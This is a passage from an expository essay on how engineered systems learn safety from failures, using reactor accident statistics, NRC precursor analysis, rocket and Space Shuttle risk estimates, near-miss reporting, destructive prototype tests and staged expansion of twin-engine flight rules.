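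They also found that the typical event had become cheaper while the worst had become more costly. The median cost of events above the threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But in the later period, events costing at least ten times as much were only about three and a half times as rare. If that pattern held at ever higher costs, the average cost of an accident would be infinite. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all 174 events. Their model gave an even chance of another accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and of one as costly as Fukushima within fifty. By 2025 there had been no new accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, which is only weak evidence against an even-odds forecast.

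Cost is an imperfect measure of danger. It depends on where people live and how large an area the government evacuates, and a fire at a fuel plant can be expensive without threatening any reactor. The researchers suspect that the industry reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if nothing else changed.

In a 2018 analysis, Wheatley and colleagues estimated the risk of damage to reactor cores more directly. They took incidents in which a core survived, estimated how likely each was to have ended in core damage, and added up those probabilities. For American reactors, the estimated risk drops about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 a year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000. Part of the drop comes from counting Three Mile Island as a certain core melt. Without it, their regional figures still imply a fall from about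 1 in 1,000 before 1980 to 1 in 17,000 since.

The probabilities behind this estimate come from risk models that may share the omissions of earlier ones. From 2000 to 2010, the American regulator's models did not cover 30 percent of the significant incidents. The method may also miss rare disasters such as extreme floods, a serious weakness after Fukushima. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022), a newer study of such incidents, attributes 95 percent of the risk to factors outside the plant. It calculates that new designs focused on those factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years for the worldwide fleet, but no fleet of such reactors has a record to check this against.

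These findings are compatible. Fewer American reactors now come close to a meltdown, while the worldwide rate of costly events has been fairly flat since about 1990. The chance of a very large accident remains unclear. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, note that for 400 reactors, past events suggest a major accident every 25 years, but probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) give an estimate of one every 2,500 years.

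The American regulator estimated a high rate of core damage for 1969–79, 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. Even at that rate, any one reactor had a better than 99.7 percent chance of getting through a given year without core damage.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons among them. All the utilities had joined by the end of 1980. The regulator required better control rooms and more training. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants rose by only two-thirds.

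*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tested whether plants then ran more safely. It studied unplanned shutdowns, most of which begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the chain reaction. A scram at high power puts heavy stress on equipment, and a second fault can then turn a small problem into a serious one. Scrams are also common enough to analyze statistically. The data imply that plants averaged more than five unplanned scrams a year in 1976–79 and fewer than two in 1986–91.

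The researchers followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation. They allowed for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous shutdown and the early problems of new plants. Compared with 1976–79, the risk of an unplanned shutdown during operation was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower (95 percent interval: 44 to 54 percent) in 1986–91. Most of the improvement came more than six years after the accident, as one might expect if it depended on training people and replacing equipment.

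The plants that had been worst before the accident improved the most, while most of the others showed no significant change. The weaker plants seem to have adopted practices that better ones already used, although some of the worst may just have been unlucky in the 1970s. Because the reforms applied to every plant, they can't be tested against a group of unreformed plants. But a halving across so many plants is hard to explain by luck, and the reforms are the most likely main cause. If so, one accident led utilities to correct many faults that had not contributed to it.

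However, the rate of common faults is an unreliable guide to the risk of rare disasters. Before the accident, Three Mile Island's first reactor had the lowest estimated shutdown risk of all 47 plants. It stood beside the reactor that melted down, and the same company owned both.

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after the sales, with those that stayed under price regulation. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all tended to fall at the sold reactors, though the estimates were imprecise. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because every day of shutdown cost them revenue. She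 warns that this incentive depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, and that her data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in research on market deregulation and nuclear safety. They found that deregulation had a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns (scrams), and the effect was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. The improvement is therefore doubtful, but neither analysis suggests that safety got worse. In recent years American reactors have each averaged fewer than one unplanned scram a year.

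### Why reactors teach slowly

If the true risk of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a world with 440 reactors would have one about every 45 years. If engineers reduced the risk at every reactor to 1 in 100,000, demonstrating the improvement with 95 percent confidence would require about 300,000 reactor-years without a core melt, which would take almost 700 years. Most reactors will close long before they have enough operating experience to determine whether they met such a target.

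Differences in plant design further limit the evidence available about each design. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme after its fatal fire in 1967, compared Apollo with American nuclear power in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980). Apollo was a single system with essentially one customer, while nuclear power had several reactor suppliers and many firms that designed and ran the rest of the plant. The pumps, pipes and controls could differ even between plants with the same reactor, so a fix for one might not suit another.

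France avoided much of this by building its reactors in a few large series, but a defect in one reactor may be present in its whole series. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at the Civaux plant, and within months the operator had shut about a dozen reactors for checks and repairs. Nobody was hurt, and the discovery at Civaux helped protect many other sites, but the country lost a large part of its electricity supply at once.

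Corrections are also expensive to install in an existing plant. The owner of Beznau in Switzerland spent about half a billion dollars on protected backup systems, which greatly reduced the risk of core damage according to the plant's own probabilistic risk assessment. An owner who doubts that an accident abroad could happen at home has a strong incentive not to spend that much. In December 1999 a storm pushed water over the sea wall at the Blayais plant in France and flooded rooms containing safety equipment. French engineers then raised their flood defences, but the generators at Fukushima were still in basements more than eleven years later.

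## Rockets and crewed spaceflight

Rockets fail far more often than airliners crash or reactors melt down. Benjamin and colleagues cite a count of 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide from 1957 to 1999, or one in 11. Developers also keep introducing new rockets, so there is enough data to estimate how often a complex machine fails the first time it operates as a whole under real conditions.

### First flights

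*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found 15 failures among 151 first and second flights of new American rockets from 1980 to 2017. It included only developers that already had at least five successful launches. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) gives a much higher failure rate. Of 29 new rockets worldwide that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002, 14 failed to do what their payloads needed. The table's split between experienced and new companies was calculated from the percentages in the article.

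| What the count covers | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two flights of new or modified rockets, experienced developers | 151 | 15 | 10% |
| First flights of truly new rockets, experienced companies | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| First flights of truly new rockets, new companies | 11 | 8 | 73% |

Leaving out the new companies lowers The Space Review's overall failure rate from 48 to 33 percent. Most of the remaining gap between its rate and Cross and Vesely's probably comes from their different definitions of a new rocket. The Space Review counts only rockets that don't derive directly from an existing one. Cross and Vesely also count an old rocket with a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of boosters, so the Atlas V alone appears nine times. Chance may have widened the gap too, since 6 failures in 18 flights is consistent with a true rate from 13 to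 59 percent.

Newcomers did little better in the 2020s. Among 14 companies that made their first attempt to reach orbit from 2020 to 2025, nine failed. The four Chinese companies all succeeded, probably because they could hire engineers and buy parts from an experienced state industry. Of the other ten, only Blue Origin succeeded, in January 2025, after almost ten years of flying a smaller rocket to the edge of space. The principles of rocket design had been public for decades, so experienced teams evidently know things that newcomers can't learn from books.

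Established developers had mixed results with the first flights of new rockets. NASA's Space Launch System (2022) and the American Vulcan (2024) succeeded, while India's SSLV (2022) and Japan's H3 (2023) failed. Europe's Ariane 6 reached orbit in July 2024 and released several satellites, but its upper stage could not make its last planned burn, so whether the flight counts as a failure depends on the definition. The H3's new main engines worked, but the flight failed because the second-stage engine, an updated version of one that had flown for years on the previous rocket, did not ignite.

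These rates depend partly on how much failure a developer is willing to accept. When a rocket carries no crew, flying it and losing it may cost less than another year of ground tests. SpaceX launched its first complete Starship in April 2023 knowing that it might well fail to reach space, as it did. NASA, by contrast, spent 11 years on the Space Launch System before its first flight, and reused engines and booster designs from the Space Shuttle. First-flight failure rates therefore reflect how well developers chose to prepare, and they might have been able to prepare much better.

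### Counting preparation in flights

A probabilistic risk assessment of a new rocket usually estimates the risk of the mature version, after engineers have removed the early faults. In a report quoted by AIP, a federation of physics societies, NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the early risks of the Space Launch System and its Orion capsule could therefore be significantly higher than calculated.

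Cross and Vesely estimate the early risk part by part from the record of earlier rockets. Their example is an imaginary rocket with three main engines, two solid-fuel boosters and two upper-stage engines. For each kind of part, they divide the number of early failures by the number flown and adjust for how many of that part the new rocket has. They then give some parts credit for being more mature. A part credited with five flights gets the failure probability they would expect after five flights without a failure.

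| Part | Failures / number flown | Number on the rocket | Risk without credit | Credit (flights) | Risk with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 / 151 | 1 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.013 |
| First-stage engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Solid-fuel boosters | 1 / 161 | 2 | 0.012 | 5 | 0.003 |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 0.040 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |
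| Separation of the nose cover | 3 / 149 | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Engine steering | 1 / 512 | 7 | 0.014 | 5 for some | 0.009 |
| Whole rocket | | | 0.134 | | 0.090 |

The total is slightly less than the sum of the parts because two parts might fail on the same flight.

The credit cuts the risk by a third, from 0.134 to 0.090, but its size is a matter of judgement. An analyst looks at a part's history, the tests and the developer's response to past failures, and then decides how many flights they are worth, which nobody has measured. In this example, every part that gets credit had already flown on other rockets. The new first-stage engine gets none, although a developer would fire such an engine on the ground many times. Cross and Vesely do allow credit for testing, and suggest that a programme that found and corrected every defect before the first flight would deserve credit for ten flights,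 which would reduce the risk to 0.013. But the cut in this example comes from earlier flights, so it does not show what preparation without them could achieve.

The value of each credited flight is doubtful too. In their figures, one clean flight nearly halves the estimated risk of the whole rocket, from 0.134 to 0.070, and five reduce it to 0.024. Some of that drop would occur even if engineers changed nothing, because a rocket that has flown five times without failing was probably one of the better ones to begin with. If a clean first flight halved the risk, second flights should fail only about half as often as first flights. But Cross and Vesely pooled first and second flights because their records looked similar. In The Space Review's data, experienced companies' second flights failed slightly more often than their first, at 38 percent.

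To combine the early risk with a PRA, they use a weighted average:

*p* = (1 − *f*) × *p*<sub>0</sub> + *f* × *p*<sub>*e*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the PRA's estimate for the mature rocket, *p*<sub>*e*</sub> is the early-flight estimate, and *f* falls from 1 to 0 as the design matures. If the PRA's estimate is 1 in 500, the early-flight estimate is 0.134 and *f* is 0.5, the result is 0.068. Halving the PRA's estimate would barely change the result. On a first flight, the result depends almost entirely on how many early faults the developer has already removed, which is the quantity analysts know least about.

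### The Space Shuttle

By the end of 2024, people had travelled to orbit in ten types of spacecraft. Only one type, Soyuz, killed its crew on its first crewed flight. Soyuz 1's parachutes failed in April 1967, killing the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov. Boeing's Starliner came close to an accident in 2024, when it partly lost control near the International Space Station. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that NASA's safety panel wants the agency to consider spreading the many "firsts" of its planned Artemis III mission over several flights.

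Nine of the ten types had flown in space without a crew before anyone rode in them. The exception was the Space Shuttle, which carried two astronauts on its first launch in April 1981. NASA flew Shuttles 135 times and lost two, each with a crew of seven. In January 1986, hot gas leaked past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters and ruptured the fuel tank. In February 2003, Columbia broke up during its return because foam from the tank had punctured a wing at launch. Both kinds of damage had occurred on earlier flights.

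Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts worked out how dangerous the early flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the latest probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents, to the Shuttle as it was at various earlier dates. She put the risk of losing the vehicle and crew at 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by early 2011 (reported in Orr 2015, *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*). Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report with slightly different figures for the early years, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

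Almost all earlier estimates of the risk were much lower. One early analysis put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Managers testified that it was 1 in 100,000, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper. The closest early estimate, 1 in 35, relied on the flight records of older solid-fuel rockets. Better methods improved the estimates only somewhat. A 1995 probabilistic risk assessment gave 1 in 131, with a pessimistic figure of 1 in 76. According to the National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy*, it left out meteoroids and orbital debris, which Benjamin and colleagues consider one of the main dangers to any spacecraft in orbit.

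The NASA paper on Challenger attributes the accident to NASA's decision during Apollo to stop estimating risk, because the early estimates were alarming enough to worry the public. NASA then designed the Shuttle without formal risk analysis and ended up with a needlessly dangerous vehicle. The early Apollo estimates were far too pessimistic. One gave astronauts less than a 5 percent chance of landing on the Moon and returning safely, but six of seven attempts succeeded. Even a poor estimate can help designers compare alternatives, though, and such a comparison might have favoured a vehicle from which the crew could escape during launch. Earlier American capsules had escape rockets or ejection seats. The Shuttle had ejection seats only for its first four flights, when it carried two people.

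Hamlin found that risk fell in steps instead of declining smoothly with each flight. It barely changed over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of danger. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the redesign after Challenger cut risk by about 40 percent and that risk fell by about 35 percent after Columbia. Combined with the earlier 80 percent increase from the change in the tank's foam, the drop after Columbia amounts to a net increase of about 17 percent (1.8 × 0.65 ≈ 1.17). Risk also rose at times when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

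The accidents led NASA to correct more than their immediate causes. After Columbia, astronauts photographed the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal meteoroid damage. After Challenger, programmers rechecked the flight software, which had played no part in the accident, and found several errors that could have killed a crew.

The software is also the Shuttle's best evidence for the value of preparation. Orr, who worked on it, estimates that testers found about 55 potentially fatal errors before the first flight. Nobody recorded how serious the errors were at the time, so he assumed that one in 50 of the 2,764 errors was that dangerous, as in later data. Some errors got through. In September 1981, astronauts in a simulator were rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain when all four main flight computers froze. The backup computer took over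 when the crew switched to it. The same fault had been in the software on the first flight, but it could appear only if the third engine failed about a second after the second one. In the hindsight assessment, software errors had a 1 in 600 chance of killing the crew on the first flight, about 2 percent of the total risk. Programmers could run the real flight computers through thousands of simulated launches on the ground, while engineers had no comparable way to test the boosters, tank and orbiter together.

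The managers who approved the first flight misjudged its risk by a factor of thousands, but a risk of 1 in 12 still gave the crew about a 92 percent chance of coming home.

### Margins for unrecognised risk

Benjamin and colleagues compared the Shuttle with three older families of rockets. In each case they describe the probability of losing the vehicle after *n* flights with a curve of the form

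*p*<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>−0.018*n*</sup>

which halves about every 40 flights. The starting value *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.72 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, 0.43 for Atlas, 0.36 for Delta and 0.13 for the Shuttle. If all of a rocket's defects were equally common and engineers removed each one as soon as it struck, this curve would correspond to defects that each strike about one flight in 55. The early Soyuz and Molniya would have had about 40 of them and the Shuttle about seven.

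The curves are a rough fit. All four have the same exponent, so they can't show whether some programmes learned faster than others, and they decline smoothly, whereas the Shuttle's risk fell in steps. The Shuttle's curve also implies about six losses by Columbia's last flight, the 113th, but only two occurred. If the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would have been about 5 percent. Either NASA was lucky or the hindsight estimates are somewhat too high.

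The comparison was meant mainly to show how much risk an assessment tends to miss. Just before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle's true risk was roughly 1 in 10, about five times the 1 in 50 that a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have found. At first use, total risk was about ten times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya and three times for Atlas. Total and known risk were nearly equal for Delta, whose developers had already learned from Thor's failures. Delta failed on its first launch in May 1960 and then succeeded 22 times in a row.

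Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive guidelines for how much to add to a calculated risk. The third column shows the results for a system with a known risk of 1 in 100.

| Conditions | Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Total risk | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelled off | 0 | 1 in 100 | All four after 125 flights |
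| Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, open management, familiar technology | About 1 | 1 in 50 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety; or new technology and more pressure, but with safety first | About 2 | 1 in 33 | Atlas |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 | 1 in 20 | Shuttle |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Up to 9 | 1 in 10 | Soyuz and Molniya |

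The guidelines are useful as a warning that even a well-run project should expect to miss about half of its initial risk, but they are a less convincing measure of what good management achieves. Data from four rocket families aren't enough to separate the effects of time pressure, new technology and hierarchy, which tended to occur together. The claim that a Shuttle programme with safety as its top priority would have needed a margin of only 2 is a judgement about a hypothetical case. Delta's record shows almost no unrecognised risk, which would justify a margin near 0, but the table gives it 1.

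The known risk of the older rockets is also uncertain, because Benjamin and colleagues inferred it from later failure rates, after most early defects had gone. A factor of ten for Soyuz therefore doesn't mean that Soviet engineers calculated a risk before the first launch and underestimated it tenfold. For the Shuttle, unrecognised risk consists mainly of the dangers that the two accidents revealed. A danger that nobody noticed and that never destroyed a Shuttle would be missing from both the known risk and the total.

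### A forecast that was too pessimistic

Forecasts based on past rockets can also overestimate risk. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, used the first 19 flights of the Falcon 9, 18 successes followed by a failure in June 2015. They assumed that its reliability on flight *T* would follow a power law like Duane's:

*R* = 1 − *αT*<sup>−*β*</sup>

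Here *α* is the chance of failure on the first flight and *β* sets how fast that chance falls. The rocket's only failure was on its latest flight, so the data alone suggested that it was getting worse. Everett and Dezfuli found improvement only because they also assumed, based on other rockets and reliability programmes, that *β* was probably positive.

One forecast put a rocket's reliability at 93.8 percent for its 20th flight and 95 percent by its 40th. NASA wanted no more than one fatal launch in 1,000. Even with an escape system that saved the crew in 85 percent of failures, the rocket would need to be 99.3 percent reliable to meet that limit. The forecast gave it only a 6 percent chance of reaching that level by flight 40. If there were no more failures, the average estimate would not reach 99.3 percent until flight 129.

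The Falcon 9 did much better than this. One exploded on the launch pad in September 2016 while SpaceX was preparing an engine test, but none failed in flight again until July 2024, after more than 300 successes. If each launch had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of even 100 successes in a row would be less than 1 percent. SpaceX probably learned faster than earlier developers because it launched more often and began landing its first stages in December 2015. Engineers could then inspect parts after successful flights, whereas the makers of older rockets usually did not recover theirs from the sea.

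### Learning from failure and from success

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, tried to separate what launch organisations learn from failures from what they learn from successes. They used the worldwide record of orbital launches from 1957 to 2004, in which failures are hard to hide, and related launch outcomes to earlier successes and failures. An organisation's chance of success rose with its number of past failures, and organisations learned more from failures than from successes. They also forgot what they had learned from successes sooner, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

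A plausible reason is that people search much harder for causes after a failure. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, notes that the Columbia commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months. A successful launch seldom gets such scrutiny, even if it came close to disaster.

However, the standard statistical method behind such findings has a serious problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which cites Madsen and Desai's result among others, applied the method to simulated data in which nobody learned anything and still found strong evidence of learning from failure.

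Suppose, for example, that four companies each launch two rockets and a coin toss decides every outcome. One company fails twice, one fails and then succeeds, one succeeds and then fails, and one succeeds twice. The two companies that failed first go from no successes to one between them, so they seem to have learned from failure. The two that succeeded first go from two successes to one, so success seems to have made them careless. Real studies have far more data and more controls, but those that compare each organisation with its own past can suffer from the same bias. When *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied improved methods to liver transplants, it found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

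Failure rates can fall because failing companies disappear, as well as because companies learn. In The Space Review's data, new companies failed on 73 percent of first flights, 57 percent of second flights and 33 percent of third flights. Many did not survive a second failure, and The Space Review attributes the improvement at least as much to their absence as to better rockets.

Engineering records are more convincing than the statistics. After the Falcon 9 failure in 2015, investigators concluded that a steel strut inside a propellant tank had probably snapped under about 2,000 pounds of force, though it was rated for 10,000. Such struts had worked on all 18 earlier flights. SpaceX tested thousands more and found several that broke well below their rating, with flaws in the grain of the steel. It stopped using that type of strut and decided to pull-test every replacement before installing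 it. SpaceX could have run these tests before the first Falcon 9 flew, just as De Havilland could have run the Comet's tank test earlier.

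## Learning from near misses, prototypes and limited use

Many faults become apparent before they destroy anything, though the Falcon 9's weak struts gave no warning in flight before the 2015 failure. People can learn about such faults by studying near misses, which share causes with accidents but stop short of the harm. Engineers can also break prototypes on purpose, or introduce a new system gradually so that early failures do little damage. These methods matter most for a transition that people have only one chance to get right.

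### Asking pilots to report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on its way to Washington and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. According to NASA (2021), the pilots told their company but had no way to share the warning with other airlines. That December a TWA 727 hit the same ridge, and the crash led to the ground-proximity rule.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report incidents and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

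Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the sender for details. NASA then removes the names and destroys the original. If a report describes a hazard that somebody could correct, NASA alerts the organisation responsible but can't order it to act. In 2023, for example, it pointed out that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct them. By the end of that year NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

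The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It rose from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, while flying became much safer. Traffic has grown, and people may also have become more willing to report. NASA does not verify the reports, and people can report only what they notice. Of the alerts from 2014 to 2023, 389 concerned airport facilities and 18 concerned engines.

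Carl Macrae studied the investigators who interpret near misses, doing fieldwork at five large airlines and two air safety agencies in Britain and Australia. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of the resulting book, *Close Calls*, explains that the work is hard partly because some near misses are difficult to detect. Everyone could see the danger when a 747 cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989, but a controller who almost confuses two call signs may never realise it, and the moment may leave no trace. Macrae calls near misses a "less pure seam" of information than accidents. He found that investigators relied on rules that encouraged people to report errors and on rules of thumb for interpreting brief departures from normal practice. His study shows how skilled people find warnings in ambiguous events, but it can't show how many accidents they prevented.

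### From an event to a probability

In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse real warning events as thoroughly as the study had analysed hypothetical accidents. The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). Plants have to report certain faults and emergencies, and screeners pick out those that might have led to core damage. In a typical year, described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports and screeners dropped 141. Nine of the remaining 24 were serious enough to count as precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth.

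To measure how serious an event was, an analyst adjusts the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to match what happened. Whatever failed gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because it might have failed on another day. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would damage the core.

The hypothetical plant described earlier has two diesel generators and a crew that fails to connect a portable pump one time in ten. If the grid fails, the probability that neither generator supplies power is 0.0005, so the conditional probability of damage is 0.0005 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000. If one generator is already out for repair when the grid fails, the probability of having no power rises to 0.0201 and the probability of damage to about 1 in 500. The plant may survive both events unharmed, but the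 second is about 40 times as likely to cause damage.

When equipment is broken but no emergency occurs, analysts calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault that raises the damage rate by 0.00004 a year and goes unnoticed for three months adds 0.00001. An event usually counts as a precursor if the added probability is at least 1 in 1,000,000. If it reaches 1 in 1,000, the NRC calls the event a significant precursor and reports it to Congress.

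On 10 August 2020 a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour damaged all six power lines connecting the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa to the grid. The reactor shut down, and both diesel generators supplied power. About ten hours later, storm debris clogged a strainer and reduced the cooling water to one of the generators. Operators bypassed the strainer and it kept running. Outside power returned about 25 hours after the plant lost it.

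The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) treats the loss of the grid and the clogged strainer as certain. It also counts a diesel fire pump as out for maintenance, although the crew could have restored it within an hour, and assumes that no outside power returns for at least 12 hours. It gives the generators and the main emergency pumps their usual failure probabilities. The mean conditional probability of core damage was 1 in 1,250, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. More than a third of the total came from one sequence, in which both generators and both steam-driven systems that pump water into the reactor fail.

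The estimate takes into account the portable pumps and generators that the NRC had required after Fukushima. Without them the probability would have been almost ten times higher, about 1 in 130. But the analysts had little data on how reliable this equipment was, so they assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. Their preliminary estimate was 1 in 1,000, the threshold for a significant precursor. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, they revised it after comments from the plant's owner and an industry group. The method is much better at separating serious events from trivial ones than at giving an exact probability.

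The NRC then estimated how a similar storm would affect eight other plants. It found that the danger depended heavily on design, and that being able to bypass a clogged strainer or cool the generators another way would reduce it significantly. The NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) passed these lessons on to other plants but did not require any changes.

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the sum of these probabilities, so counting near misses isn't enough to measure the risk. The sum also depends on models that omit some dangers. The NRC's models did not cover earthquakes at all plants until the end of 2017, and most still leave out fires or floods that start inside a plant, which analysts have to consider separately.

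Still, older precursors suggest that plant operators had learned something from Three Mile Island. Relief valves failed to close properly, as one had there, at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986. Both times operators shut a backup valve behind the faulty one, which the crew at Three Mile Island did only after more than two hours.

### When survival looks like safety

A near miss can also make people more willing to take a risk. In November 1981, on the Shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its boosters. The design did not allow for any erosion. But as more Shuttles came back safely with eroded rings, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer gradually came to accept limited erosion. They argued that rings with deeper cuts had still sealed in tests, and that each joint had a second ring behind the first. However, the two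 rings did not fail independently, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues conclude in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the second ring made decision-makers overconfident before Challenger's launch.

Earlier shuttle flights had given evidence that cold weather was dangerous. The commission that investigated Challenger found heat damage to O-rings on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were probably near freezing. The night before the launch, the manufacturer's engineers argued for a delay because of the cold, but the discussion of past flights focused on those with damage. One of these had been warm, so the pattern was hard to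 see without the undamaged flights.

NASA accepted foam strikes in much the same way. The Shuttle's fuel tank was not supposed to shed foam, but it did so on 65 of the 79 missions for which the Columbia investigators had usable pictures. Large pieces had come off the same part of the tank on at least six flights before Columbia's last, most recently in October 2002. NASA mostly treated the damage as a maintenance problem and kept flying. At 95 percent confidence, six such losses without a fatal accident rule out only a chance above 39 percent that the next one will be fatal.

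In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat near misses as successes. In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. In further experiments, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. All of them received data on failures, and those who also learned of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often.

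A Bayesian would accept some of this, since each harmless storm is weak evidence that storms are less dangerous than they seemed. But Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The experiments didn't put a real rover at risk, so they can't show how strong the effect would be at NASA, though the Shuttle's history suggests that it also occurs in real missions.

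How people interpret a near miss also affects the risks they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. People took more risks if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were encouraged to take precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The NRC's method incorporates the second interpretation, because it always allows for the possibility that a generator will fail even if it worked last time.

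Even experts can disagree about how to interpret near misses. Leveson and colleagues point out that Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons could be evidence either that people have been lucky or that the safeguards work well.

### Breaking prototypes

Testing a structure until it breaks leaves less room for this disagreement. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe until they broke, at about 1.45 times the largest load it expected in service. The rules required 1.5, so Airbus strengthened the wings. If the engineers had stopped the test at 1.4, they would have learned only that the wings could bear that load.

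A destructive test can also correct a calculation that nobody could safely check in normal use. In July 1954 American engineers destroyed BORAX-I, a small reactor in the Idaho desert, by rapidly ejecting a control rod. The reactor released about 135 megajoules of energy instead of the predicted 80. The error did no harm because the reactor was expendable and the operators were far away.

However, testing a prototype reveals only the faults that the test brings out. In 2012, inspectors found cracks in brackets inside the wings of A380s that had been in service for only a few years. The cracks came partly from stresses created when workers fitted the brackets, and an earlier test that bent a wing until it broke had not revealed them.

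### Widening use in stages

Until 1985, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA then began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. From 1988 it allowed 180 minutes if the rate was below about once in 50,000 hours, normally after a year of flying under the 120-minute limit.

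Shutting down one engine is rarely dangerous near an airport, so airlines could collect data on shutdowns at little risk. At the stricter rate of one per 50,000 engine hours, the chance that the second engine fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, if engines fail independently. Regulators could therefore estimate the risk of losing both engines without waiting for it to happen.

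The estimate doesn't cover causes that can stop both engines, such as running out of fuel, and single-engine shutdowns had provided little evidence about this danger. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak and glided to the Azores. All 306 people aboard survived.

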